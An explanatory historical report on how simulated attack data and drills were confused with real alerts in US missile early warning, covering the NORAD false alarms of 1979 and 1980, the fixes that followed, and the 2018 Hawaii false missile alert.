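# Confusion between drills and real alerts in automated military early warning

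## How does missile warning work, and why does it carry simulated attacks?

A missile early-warning system is a network of sensors, computers and command posts that detects missiles in flight and warns national leaders before the warheads land. The armed forces that run these systems also use them for exercises, or drills, in which people or machines respond to an invented event. Drills often use simulated data, meaning artificial sensor readings or messages that imitate those of a real attack. Because a drill may run on the same equipment as real warning operations, people can mistake one for the other. Warning staff have taken simulated missiles for real ones, people in real emergencies have assumed they were in a drill, and states have mistaken other states' exercises for preparations for war. Software has done much of the sorting of data in these systems for decades, and militaries are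 now adding AI, so this confusion is a problem for machines as well as operators.

The US system of 1979 and 1980 is the best documented because a series of false alarms in those years led Congress and its auditors to investigate.

### From launch to decision

The first report of an attack would have come from one of three satellites, which detected the infrared radiation from burning missile motors. Each satellite stayed over a fixed point on the earth, about 21,000 nautical miles up. *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications* (Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard, 1981), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, put the flight time of a Soviet intercontinental missile at as little as 30 minutes, and of a submarine-launched missile at less than half that. The satellites would report soon after launch. This left 25 to 30 minutes of warning for a land-based missile, according to the National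 Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records on the false alarms.

Ground radars would detect the missiles next. Two new ones, in Massachusetts and California, would pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes. The big radars in Greenland, Alaska and England would detect intercontinental missiles several minutes later, roughly 15 minutes before impact. Some older radars gave only three to seven minutes' warning of a launch from a submarine near the coast.

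Most of this data went first to Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, the underground headquarters of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command. Its computer system, 427M, had 84 machines and more than 10 million software instructions, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. One segment received, formatted and routed every message, and another interpreted the sensor reports and displayed the result. NORAD then passed its analysis to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and that centre's backup in Maryland.

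The satellites and the two new radars also sent data directly to all four command posts. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated for the Armed Services Committee, explains that duty officers therefore had two displays of a submarine attack, one straight from the sensors and one that NORAD had computed. Data from all the other sensors reached the officers only through NORAD.

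If the displays showed any sign of a threat, or even ambiguous data, the duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference by telephone to compare what they had. It ended when NORAD's commander judged whether North America was under threat. If the commander thought it might be, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started the first steps to protect the forces. The next level up was the missile attack conference, which included the president and which nobody had ever convened when Hart and Goldwater wrote.

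Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, described a conference at the middle level in the memo *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). The Pentagon put him into a threat assessment conference at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, after one of three radars on the West Coast had reported, "with high confidence", a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom wrote that he heard NORAD repeat its confidence in the system and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The Pentagon duty officer considered a further call, codenamed NUCFLASH, that would have brought in the secretary of defense, but did not make it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact passed. The object was a spent rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom added that the White House switchboard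 could have reached the president instantly, but that there was only uncertain data to give him.

Only the president could order a nuclear launch, and Robert Gates, a White House staffer at the time and later CIA director, put the time for that decision at three to seven minutes. That was the time available for launch on warning, which means firing land-based missiles after sensors detect an attack and before the first warhead arrives to destroy them in their silos. Once the northern radars confirmed an attack, 15 minutes remained. A 1975 RAND study allowed about seven of those minutes for the missiles to reach high altitude after the president's order, which left about eight for the conferences, the call to the president and the decision. Analysts at McDonnell Douglas, an aerospace company, thought that sending and executing the order would take all 15 minutes, while Bruce Blair, a former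 launch officer, says the missiles needed three at most.

These estimates come from records on launch on warning that the National Security Archive (2019) assembled. The policy entered the US war plan in the late 1970s over internal objections. Odom wanted it cancelled because the warning systems were "just not good enough", while its defenders valued it as a deterrent. The Reagan administration settled on a directive under which the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning but would leave Soviet planners unsure. Hamre and colleagues pointed out that better sensors do little to relieve the pressure, because they give the president more information but no more time.

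*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026), a close reading of a 2011 US Strategic Command document, reports that newer infrared satellites have since largely replaced the old ones, upgraded radars also serve missile defence, and the senior calls are now "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences. The basic path is the same. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) still describes a rule that at least two independent sensor systems must detect a threat before an alert goes out.

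### Two kinds of sensor, and a great many ambiguous signals

That rule exists because a single sensor often detects things other than missile launches. Various phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground give off infrared radiation much like a missile's, and a satellite sensitive enough to detect every launch will also pick up many of them. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979, about four a day, on matters other than threatening or ambiguous launches. Some merely followed a change in a sensor's position or settings. Another 78 conferences dealt with detections that might have threatened North America. The corresponding figures for the first half of 1980 were 2,159 and 69. NORAD staff thought that computer or communications faults also produced false information two or three times a year, though nobody kept records before June 1980.

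Very little of this led to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater list four such conferences for 1979 and 1980. GAO lists a fifth, on 6 June 1980, but that is probably a mistake. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from the same day, reports that staff kept the alarm below that level.

The main filter is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two types of sensor that rely on different physical effects. An infrared satellite detects the heat of a missile's motor, and a radar detects a solid object by its echo, so whatever causes a false alarm in one should not cause one in the other. The McDonnell Douglas analysts called the probability of matching false alarms from two such systems "infinitesimal".

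A rough calculation shows the basis for that confidence. Suppose satellites and radars each produce one convincing false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes. If the causes are unrelated, the two alarms overlap only if one starts within ten minutes before or after the other. That is a 20-minute window in a year of 525,600 minutes, or about one chance in 26,000 per year.

Everything depends on the causes being unrelated, and with simulated data they are not. Whoever writes a realistic attack for a full rehearsal will include the infrared reports and the radar tracks to match, since confirming one against the other is part of what the crew has to practise. If that scenario enters the chain at a point after the sensors, the two sources agree every time. Dual phenomenology still works in such a case, but only for someone who goes back to the sensors and asks what they are reporting. (The October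 1979 scare ended for want of a second radar, which is a weaker check, because both radars measure the same kind of thing.)

### Why anyone puts an invented attack into the system

Feeding simulated data into a warning system at a chosen point is called injection, and the people who do it have good reasons.

The most obvious reason for simulating attacks is training. The kind of attack the system is built to detect has never happened, so crews can only practise with simulations. Blair recalls practising launch on warning a hundred times as a missile officer between 1972 and 1974. Hart and Goldwater worried about whether this training struck the right balance between following a checklist and using judgment, but no one proposed doing without it.

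Programmers also need simulated attacks to test software. NORAD was still writing and correcting the programs for its 427M computers while those computers were handling real warnings. The most important load to test, hundreds of missiles at once, never occurs in peacetime, so programmers have to simulate it. Before the false alarm of November 1979, in which test data reached live screens, they did so on the warning computers themselves. Afterwards NORAD set up a functional duplicate of the system at another site for $16 million, a cost that helps explain why it had not had one before.

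NORAD also sent messages continuously to the other command posts to confirm that its circuits to them were open. Until mid-1980, each of these messages had the format of a real attack report, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. Using the real format tested the receiving equipment as well as the circuit, because the equipment had to accept and display the message. It also meant that a routine check differed from an attack report only in the value of a few digits.

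End-to-end testing checks that a report entering the system at one end comes out correctly at the other. Of the purposes simulated attacks serve, it is the hardest to achieve any other way, because a test on a duplicate system shows only that the duplicate works. GAO told Congress in 1985 that NORAD's computers and those of other commands did not process data identically, so a correct picture in one place did not guarantee a correct picture elsewhere. To find out whether the equipment, wiring and crew in place on a given night would pass on a warning, operators have to test the live system, meaning the equipment and circuits that would carry a real warning at that moment.

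The live procedure therefore still includes rehearsal. In the 2011 instruction that Hayes analyses, the first spoken report of a missile launch to regional commands follows a fixed script, which the speaker prefaces with "exercise, exercise, exercise" when required. This phrase is a status label, which shows whether a message is real, exercise or test. Equipment can also move from training to live use. The instruction describes a set of ground-station equipment in Colorado Springs that is used to train new operators and may also replace a damaged or destroyed station in the field.

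Injecting a simulated attack closer to the sensor tests more of the warning chain. But every stage after that point handles the simulated missiles as if they were real, unless the data marks them as simulated and each stage preserves the mark.

### Three ways to get it wrong

If the mark is missing or nobody notices it, someone may mistake exercise or test data for a real event. This drill-as-real error is the one to fear in a system built around launch on warning.

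The opposite error, real-as-drill, is treating a real event as exercise or test data. Hart and Goldwater raised a similar concern when they asked whether the controllers who had dealt so well with erroneous data in June 1980 could have coped with a real attack that arrived just after it. Experience encourages this error, since an officer who had dismissed all 78 possible threats in 1979 would have been right every time. There is also a trade-off between the two errors, because anything that makes staff readier to dismiss a strange report as a test makes them readier to dismiss a true one.

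In the third kind of confusion, a foreign state watches an exercise and mistakes it for an attack or for preparations to attack. Labels inside the exercising state's computers can't help, because the observer never sees them. A minor case of this led to one of the four threat assessment conferences. On 15 March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine-launched missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. Launches there were not unusual, but Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported the same day that the "fan" of possible paths for one missile took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Of the other three conferences, one arose from simulated data, one from the falling rocket body and one from a faulty chip, so two of the four began with a test or training.

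False alarms with natural or hardware causes involve no simulated attack, although histories of nuclear near-misses tend to list them with alarms that do. In 1960 the warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack. In September 1983 a malfunction in the Soviet system indicated that US missiles were on their way, but a duty officer doubted the warning and kept it from going further, as The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) recounts.

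A simulated attack is harder to reject than a fault, because a fault seldom looks much like a real attack. In June 1980 the command posts rejected a faulty chip's output within minutes for three reasons: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible sequence, and different posts had different numbers. A good simulation follows a sensible sequence, and if it enters the system before the data is sent out to the command posts, they all receive the same numbers. The test attack of November 1979 had the unmistakable signatures of an all-out strike and appeared at all four posts, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Of the three checks, the officers on duty could rely only on whether the sensors showed an attack.

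## How did simulated attacks reach live screens at NORAD?

On the morning of 9 November 1979, the missile warning display in Cheyenne Mountain showed a mass Soviet attack that came from a test scenario for NORAD's new 427M computers. The officers on duty had a few minutes to find out that the attack wasn't real. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded the fullest official account of those minutes, a memo from Secretary of Defense Harold Brown to President Carter.

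### Six minutes in November 1979

Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they started the procedure for a mass raid. By then, NORAD's computers had already sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, because they were designed to forward any attack report automatically and handled the test scenario like any other report. Officers at SAC, the Pentagon and the backup centre in Maryland soon saw the same simulated missiles.

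Doubts arose within 60 seconds because the data that SAC and the Pentagon received directly from the sensors did not match the display. NORAD's own staff noticed the mismatch after about a minute. The infrared satellites, their communication links and the radars were all working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although the display showed more than 200 on their way.

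The fact that the sensors had detected no missiles was evidence against an attack because the sensors were working. If a satellite link had been down that morning, the officers would have had a detailed picture of an attack and no data from that satellite to check it against.

The Pentagon's deputy director for operations convened a threat assessment conference. The test data stopped after three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation. Brown wrote that the conference judged the attack spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm, so nobody convened the higher call that would have included the president.

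According to the National Security Archive, NORAD still launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post, a Boeing 747 for directing a nuclear war, left Andrews Air Force Base without the president or the secretary of defense on board. Brown listed both launches among that morning's problems and told Carter that the rules for them were under review. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), a briefing for NATO allies, attributed the fighter launches to an earlier alert. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied the false alarms, later found that there had been no such alert.

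Brown also told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved and that no nuclear unit had raised its alert. Later accounts differ. The Union of Concerned Scientists says bomber crews went to their planes, and Kimball (2019) of the Arms Control Association says bombers and missiles were put on full alert. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, reports only that Minuteman missile crews received a preliminary warning. That is compatible with Brown's account, since crews can receive a warning without being ordered to act. The claim about bomber crews probably comes from confusion with June 1980, when they did start their engines. Brown had reasons to play the episode down, but he was writing a top secret memo to a president who could have checked it.

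### Eight minutes, 2,200 missiles and a call at 3 a.m.

The accounts differ on other details. In a 2020 headline, the National Security Archive wrote that NORAD concluded "Attack Was Underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. The headline appears to be missing the word "no". The Air Force Historical Foundation writes that NORAD took those eight minutes to become confident that "no strategic attack was underway", and nothing in Brown's memo suggests that NORAD concluded the opposite. The six-minute figure may measure the time to the conference's verdict, and the eight-minute figure the time to NORAD's formal statement of confidence. The missile counts are also compatible, because Brown's figure of just over 200 covers only submarine-launched missiles.

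The best-known story about 9 November 1979 probably describes events on a different day. Robert Gates wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. In 2012 the National Security Archive dated these calls to 9 November 1979, as did the surviving version of Kimball's essay, Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). UPI (2019) put the alarm itself at 3 a.m.

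But the November alarm came shortly before nine in the morning, as Forden notes, while an alarm on 3 June 1980 began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time. Odom wrote of the June alarm, "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". The screens in June showed 200, 220 and 2,020 missiles at different times, close to the numbers Gates remembered. Kimball updated the essay in 2020, after the release of new documents, and moved the call to 3 June. The only detail in Gates's version that points to November is the explanation that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer. Gates heard the story second-hand and published it in 1996, so his account could easily combine the two alarms. The evidence for June is circumstantial but much stronger than the evidence for November.

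On 13 November the Soviet ambassador delivered an oral message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complaining about the incident. Secretary of State Vance passed it to Carter the same day (Vance, 1979). Brezhnev asked what kind of mechanism allowed such incidents and said there should be no errors in these matters, "not 99, but all 100 per cent". He was also alarmed by reports that neither the president nor the secretary of defense had known, which meant that the world could be "on the brink of a precipice" without US leaders knowing.

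Those reports came from the US press. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) summarises one, in which defence officials said the alert had not seemed urgent enough to notify anyone at the top. In 2012 the National Security Archive thought officials had misled the reporter, because it dated a call to Brzezinski to this alert. If the call came in June 1980, the reporter was right and so was Brezhnev. Senator Hart raised the same question when NORAD briefed him in December 1979. The briefers did not deny that top officials had not been notified, and explained that NORAD had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start.

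Washington treated Brezhnev's message mainly as part of the argument over new nuclear missiles in Europe, which NATO was due to settle in December. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called it "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign" and wanted a sharp reply. Marshall Shulman, the adviser on Soviet policy, objected in a State Department (1979) memo that the United States would also worry if it learned that the Soviets had scrambled a dozen planes in a similar false alert. He added that such alerts were not rare and that there was "a complacency" about handling them. The hard-liners won, and on 4 December a mid-level official told the Soviet embassy that Brezhnev's message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". The Soviets answered that their concern had been "profound and natural". It is still unclear whether their intelligence services had detected the US aircraft taking off or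 whether Moscow only read about it in the newspapers.

### Nobody found the wrong tape

The State Department told the allies that part of "a recorded test scenario" had gone out by mistake. The scenario was for testing software, and nobody established that a person had picked the wrong tape. But newspapers reported at the time, from Pentagon briefings, that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. Gates, Forden and the Union of Concerned Scientists all repeat some version of this account, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

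Hartinger (1980), the commander of NORAD, reported to the Air Force chief of staff on 14 March 1980 that a review board, similar to those that investigate aircraft accidents, had spent four months investigating the cause. The board mainly suspected a device called the Message Generator Recorder. It delayed its report for a final test on 14 February, but still could not make the device fail in the way it must have failed in November. Hartinger left open whether the cause was "human error, computer error, or a combination of both" (quotation corrected for a poor scan).

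In each account, the computer running the test was connected to the computers carrying live warnings. As an immediate remedy, Brown forbade anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating with and notifying everyone concerned. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, describes a test tape on a machine that was linked by human error to the operational system. Smith, in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an article for a US military base, says that the test was meant for an off-line backup. GAO's description of the 427M suggests why the test and live computers could be connected so easily. Its communications segment had two computers, one handling live data and the other standing by to take over, which it could do only if it could reach the live circuits quickly.

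Better training or a brighter label might keep a technician from loading the wrong tape, but if the fault lay in the connection, a careful technician with the right tape could have had the same accident. NORAD officials had foreseen the danger. They told Hart that they had recommended a separate, isolated computer for testing and that the request had been refused for "lack of funds".

### Two more leaks in March 1980

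Hartinger assured the chief of staff in a letter that "stringent safeguards" were in place to prevent a repetition. In the nine days before the letter, test data had twice entered the warning system as real data.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) contains two memos on these incidents, one by the Joint Staff and one by William Perry, then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. The first incident happened on 5 March at the new submarine-warning radar in California, which was not yet in service. Staff there were feeding it simulated targets while a general watched from NORAD. Two runs went well. During the third, the radar's computer "correlated" one simulated target as real, meaning that it classed a simulated missile as an actual one when matching detections to objects, and reported it to NORAD. NORAD convened a missile display conference a minute later and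 dismissed the report, since a radar that was not in service could not give a valid warning. This time the software caused the error, rather than someone connecting the wrong machine or throwing the wrong switch.

Radar operators in Moorestown, New Jersey, had made a similar mistake on 28 October 1962, the last day of the Cuban missile crisis, when they told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to land near Tampa, Florida. No explosion followed. Sagan found in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the operators had been running a test tape of a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they mistook the combination for an attack. A real object on the same screen makes a simulated missile much more convincing, and this overlap can happen without anyone planning it.

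The second incident of March 1980 came a day after the first. NORAD, SAC, the Pentagon and one of the satellite ground stations were holding a six-hour simulation test. Two hours in, staff at a data distribution centre told the ground station in Australia to throw a switch. The switch ended up in the wrong position, and the station transmitted test data as real. In the memos, the Joint Staff blamed the operator in Australia, while Perry blamed an operator at Buckley, a base in Colorado, for giving the wrong order.

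This was close to a repeat of November, since invented data again reached the command posts without anything to mark it as invented. Yet no forces reacted, and NORAD held a missile display conference within four minutes. The organisers had taken three precautions:

- They had notified and briefed all participants 72 hours in advance, so an officer who saw missiles during those six hours already had a likely explanation.
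- Override lights in the NORAD command centre showed that a test was running, which helped anyone who had forgotten the notice or come on shift since.
- A voice line connected all the users throughout, so they could ask the test team about the data at once. In November the officers had to set up the call first, and there was no test team on it.

All three work by telling people what to expect, and none of them stops the data. The drawback is that for six hours everyone in the chain had good reason to disbelieve any missile report, and they would have disbelieved a report of a real launch too. Perry told the secretary of defense that the test procedures had prevented a false alert, but he was uneasy enough to send an assistant secretary, Gerald Dinneen, to NORAD the next day to look for further measures.

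### A routine message that looked like an attack

The false alarms of May and June 1980 arose from a routine test message, not a simulated attack. NORAD checked its circuits with messages that looked like attack reports but had zeros for the number of missiles, so any fault that changed a zero produced a report of an attack.

The fault arose in a multiplexer, a small computer that put the results of NORAD's analysis into messages for transmission. A chip in it began to fail and wrote 2s in place of some of the zeros. In binary, 0 (0000) and 2 (0010) differ by one bit, so wrongly switching on that bit can turn 000 into 002 or 200. The 2s appeared at random in different parts of the message and at different command posts. Borning points out that the messages had none of the standard protections against corrupted data that commercial networks already used. NORAD's own display received its information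 by another route, so NORAD, the one headquarters that could have recognised the mistake, could not see it.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, gives the sequence. On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody reacted, and NORAD began a technical investigation but went on using the equipment. Then came the night of 3 June, here with times counted from the first false display:

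| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | SAC's display shows two submarine-launched missiles; 18 seconds later the number has risen, and it soon reaches 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders its bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles, supposedly from the northern radars |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's display begins to show 200 missiles; the duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
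| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's display shows 220 intercontinental missiles that have all already landed |
| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

SAC had telephoned NORAD near the start and learned that NORAD had no sign of a launch. By Borning's count, about 100 B-52 crews went to their aircraft anyway, because SAC's rules told the duty officer to alert them at any indication of an attack. This precaution was meant to save the bombers if the warning proved true, and Hart and Goldwater thought it prudent.

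The duty officer at the Pentagon made things worse while trying to settle the matter. Everyone on the line already believed the data was false, and according to Hart and Goldwater, the officer convened the higher-level threat assessment conference to make sure all parties knew it. But under standing procedures, that conference was also a signal to prepare for an attack. Pacific Command's airborne command post got ready to leave Hawaii, took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, and stayed up for several hours.

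The fault recurred on 6 June at 3:38 in the afternoon. NORAD had added software to catch the error, then returned its computers to their 3 June configuration in the hope that the fault would happen again and could be identified. The new software missed it. NORAD was in effect running an experiment on the live system, so the false missile warnings reached SAC, and bomber crews started their engines for a second time.

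The command posts had used an open telephone line since the first alarm. It had made the switch error in March harmless, but it did not keep SAC's crews in their barracks in June, because SAC's rule required action before anyone had time to talk. It did help limit what followed. NORAD declared within minutes that it had no confidence in the displays. There was no threat assessment conference, and the president's airborne command post, which had taxied into position on 3 June, did not move this time, as Odom reported to the White House that day. SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

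Engineers eventually became fairly sure, though not certain, that a 46-cent integrated circuit had caused the fault. Four laboratories and companies examined the chip and ruled out tarnish as the reason it failed. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected circuit to fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. In both the November and June investigations, the suspected device worked normally when tested.

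### What NORAD repaired

Investigators and contractors then went through the whole system. One team inspected more than 3,000 wires in some 400 circuits and found errors both in the wiring and in the documents that described it. The main changes, with the failure that each addressed, were these:

| Repair | Failure it addressed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on connecting the test computer to the main system without notice | November 1979: a test scenario reached live displays | Odom |
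| Separate test site for $16 million, with no electrical connection to Cheyenne Mountain | November 1979: programmers had to test on the warning computers | GAO |
| New format for line checks, with no field for missile numbers | June 1980: a corrupted line check became an attack report | Hart and Goldwater |
| Error-checking codes on messages | June 1980: command posts accepted corrupted messages | Hart and Goldwater |
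| Software that compares each outgoing message with the data it came from | June 1980: the multiplexer changed messages after the analysis | GAO |
| Display of outgoing messages at NORAD, and an alarm when an attack report goes out | June 1980: NORAD could not see what it was sending | Hart and Goldwater |
| Release of all outgoing warnings by NORAD's commander | June 1980: warnings went out with no human check | GAO |
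| Permanently open voice circuits between command posts | 3 June 1980: officers took time to compare their displays | Department of Defense |
| SAC waits for NORAD's confidence report or direct sensor data before alerting bombers | June 1980: crews started engines on a display that no sensor supported | Budura (1980), in *3/6 June False Indications* |

Meanwhile, NORAD ran its warnings through a backup computer with different hardware and software. This avoided the multiplexer, but officers lost some displays they used to judge the details of an attack.

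The repairs included error-checking codes. The simplest kind is a parity bit, an extra binary digit that makes the number of 1s in a message even. If one bit flips, the number of 1s becomes odd and the receiver detects the error. If two bits flip, the number is even again and the error passes. A false count of 2020 in place of 0000 is a double error of this kind, so one parity bit for the whole number would have missed it. NORAD therefore also adopted a cyclic redundancy check. The sender treats the message as a long binary number, divides it by a fixed divisor using a special arithmetic, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and compares the remainders. With a 16-bit remainder, for instance, the check would miss random corruption about once in 65,000 cases.

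The sender has to calculate the remainder before the message reaches the unreliable equipment. Otherwise, a faulty multiplexer that wrote a 2 and then calculated the remainder would send a false message with a valid check. No code of this kind could have stopped the November alarm, because the test scenario travelled through the system uncorrupted and would have passed every such check.

The separate test site did address the cause of the November false alert. Once the Air Force wanted the site, approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months took less than two, and it began work on 29 September 1980. GAO was too hopeful in expecting that this type of false alert would not recur now that NORAD no longer tested on the live system. The site allowed programmers to try out software elsewhere, but the 6 March test used real stations and circuits, which no duplicate in Colorado Springs could replace.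 Such tests continued. Smith describes a unit of 18 people, set up in 1980, that still reconfigures the working warning systems for about 150 tests and exercises a year and keeps all participants on a voice conference throughout.

According to Smith, none of these has gone wrong since 1980, but that claim comes from the unit itself. According to the same article, the president received a warning in 1979 and Soviet forces raised their readiness in response. Neither event appears in Brown's memo or the other declassified papers.

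### Did the system work?

In his November memo, Brown admitted mistakes and "real concern", but argued that the episode gave "considerable reassurance" because several independent paths led from the sensors to the officers, people could override the computer, and the system corrected errors before they could cascade. Summarizing this for Carter, Brzezinski said the system had been "vindicated", a stronger word than any Brown had used.

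By June Brown was less comfortable. The new alarms came from failing equipment rather than improper test procedures, so in his words they "weaken further my confidence in the computer system". He still trusted what he called the human safeguards. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the country had not been close to nuclear war, and so did Borning, who was otherwise very critical of NORAD's computers. By contrast, Bowsher (1985), the head of GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

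Sagan rejects the idea that a failure with a harmless ending is a success. If Soviet missile tests had coincided with a false alarm, or if relations had been worse, officers might have launched the bombers or gone further. The frequency of ambiguous detections gives a rough idea of how likely such a coincidence was. If the 69 conferences on possible threats in the first half of 1980 fell at random, the chance that one would fall within a given 32 minutes, the length of the June alarm, was about one in 120. For eight minutes at the 1979 rate, it was about one in 840. The odds are small for one alarm but grow with each further alarm, and in a crisis Soviet launches and US suspicion would not stay at peacetime levels. Borning also cautions that officers would be less ready to blame the computer in a time of tension.

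Sagan also charges that officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless technician for faults that the organisation had built in. The documents largely support this. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but did not get one until after the accident. Error-checking codes already existed in 1980. The 427M system was also late. GAO found that eight contractors had been working under four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD, and that the Joint Chiefs and the Air Force had made NORAD use standard military computers that were unsuitable for processing data as it arrived. NORAD spent nearly a quarter of its software effort working around this. The system's first operational stage, originally due in 1976, had slipped to November 1981. On the original schedule, programmers would not have been testing an unfinished system on live warning computers in 1979.

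The two official investigations reached more limited conclusions than Sagan. Hart and Goldwater were disturbed to find responsibility for missile warning split among four commands, but saw no evidence that this had contributed to the June alarms. GAO blamed procedural errors and a lack of software checks on outgoing messages. NORAD had also learned something, since it launched no fighters in June and the March precautions worked.

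Blair objected that by adding launch on warning to its war plan, the country gave up its strongest protection against a false alarm, which was to wait until warheads had landed. Under that plan, the same six minutes of confusion used up much of the time for a decision. Brown's reassurance depends on officers resolving every false alarm within that time. Blair reported that warning failures continued after 1980, although they no longer set off alerts, and Bowsher told Congress in 1985 that false events "have not stopped".

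This evidence supports Brown's account of what happened on 9 November and Sagan's explanation of why it could happen. Officers quickly recognized that the attack on the screen was false because working sensors did not show one, but it appeared there because their superiors had left a way for test data to reach the screen. Forden adds that each repair dealt with the previous accident, and only seven months separated the November and June accidents.

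Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause a real one "to be ignored".

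## Why have trained people confused drills and emergencies, in both directions?

NORAD's officers in 1979 and 1980 could check whether working sensors showed an attack, but the warning officers of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency had no sensors. They relied on a telephone call from US Pacific Command to tell them of a missile, and would then have minutes to warn the public. On 13 January 2018, one of them mistook a simulated call for a real one and sent a missile warning to phones, radios and televisions across the state.

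Two investigations reconstructed what happened. The state's investigator, a retired general, reported on 29 January 2018 in *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018). The other investigation was by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which sets the technical rules for US public alerts. Its staff attorney presented the first findings the next day in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), and the final report came out in April.

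### A drill that sounded like an attack

Hawaii had spent the previous year testing its warning system, and by Oliveira's count the watch staff had practised the missile checklist 26 times. Each drill began with a phone call from an officer pretending to be Pacific Command. It ended with a test message that was supposed to go no further than the federal gateway that distributes alerts.

The night shift ran one such drill in the early hours of 13 January without trouble. Its supervisor then decided to run another at the eight o'clock shift change, without telling the officers, because a real attack at that moment would be especially hard to handle. According to an FCC official's Senate testimony, *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), the supervisor mentioned the plan to the incoming day supervisor only minutes beforehand. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing night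 shift, so was not in the watch centre when it started.

At about 8:05 the night supervisor telephoned the watch centre and played a recording over the speaker. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the text in between was written for a real attack and included the sentence "this is not a drill". The others in the room heard "exercise" and knew it was a drill. The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise". He sent the live alert at 8:07.

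So the recording contained two contradictory statements about whether the alert was real, and the officers had to know which one to disregard. "This is not a drill" is meant to stop people from mistaking a real attack for an exercise. In Hawaii, the phrase has what the FCC called a "regrettable resonance" because it was part of the warning sent during the attack on Pearl Harbor. Using it in a drill makes the drill more convincing, but also teaches staff that the phrase can be false, so they may doubt it in a real attack.

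The investigators disagree about who put "this is not a drill" in the supervisor's recording. Wiley said that the recording departed from the agency's standard drill script. Oliveira found that the supervisor had recorded the notification text from the agency's own checklist manual, which contained both "real world" and "this is not a drill". He recommended rewriting that text for drills, which would make little sense if the supervisor had simply improvised. Oliveira also found that the checklist gave so little detail that shifts ran the drill in noticeably different ways, so both men may be describing the same confused procedure.

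The label was also weak because it was spoken. Once the recording ended, nothing in the room showed that a drill was on, whereas lights in the command centre showed it throughout the NORAD test of 6 March 1980. An officer who missed the word during a busy handover had no chance to hear it again. The behaviour of colleagues would not have helped, because to anyone who believed the attack was real, a well-run drill looked just like a competent response to it. One colleague reported that the siren had been activated, as the drill required, and another started the countdown to impact. The officer at the terminal waited for the siren report before he acted.

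Even the written checklist could mislead the officers. It marked the siren, the calls to the counties and the closing of the steel doors as "simulated", but it marked activating the alert system as "actual". This was because the officers did operate the alert software, although they were supposed to pick only the test message.

### Did he misunderstand, or misclick?

The public first heard that an employee had sent the alert by mistake during a drill. Officials disclosed only later that he had believed an attack was under way, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Hawaii didn't have plan ready to manage missile alerts, report says*.

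An officer could easily have clicked the wrong alert. The test alert and the real one were in the same drop-down menu and used the same login. For both, the software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" and did not show the text again. The agency had installed this program only in mid-December, and many of the staff thought their training on it was inadequate.

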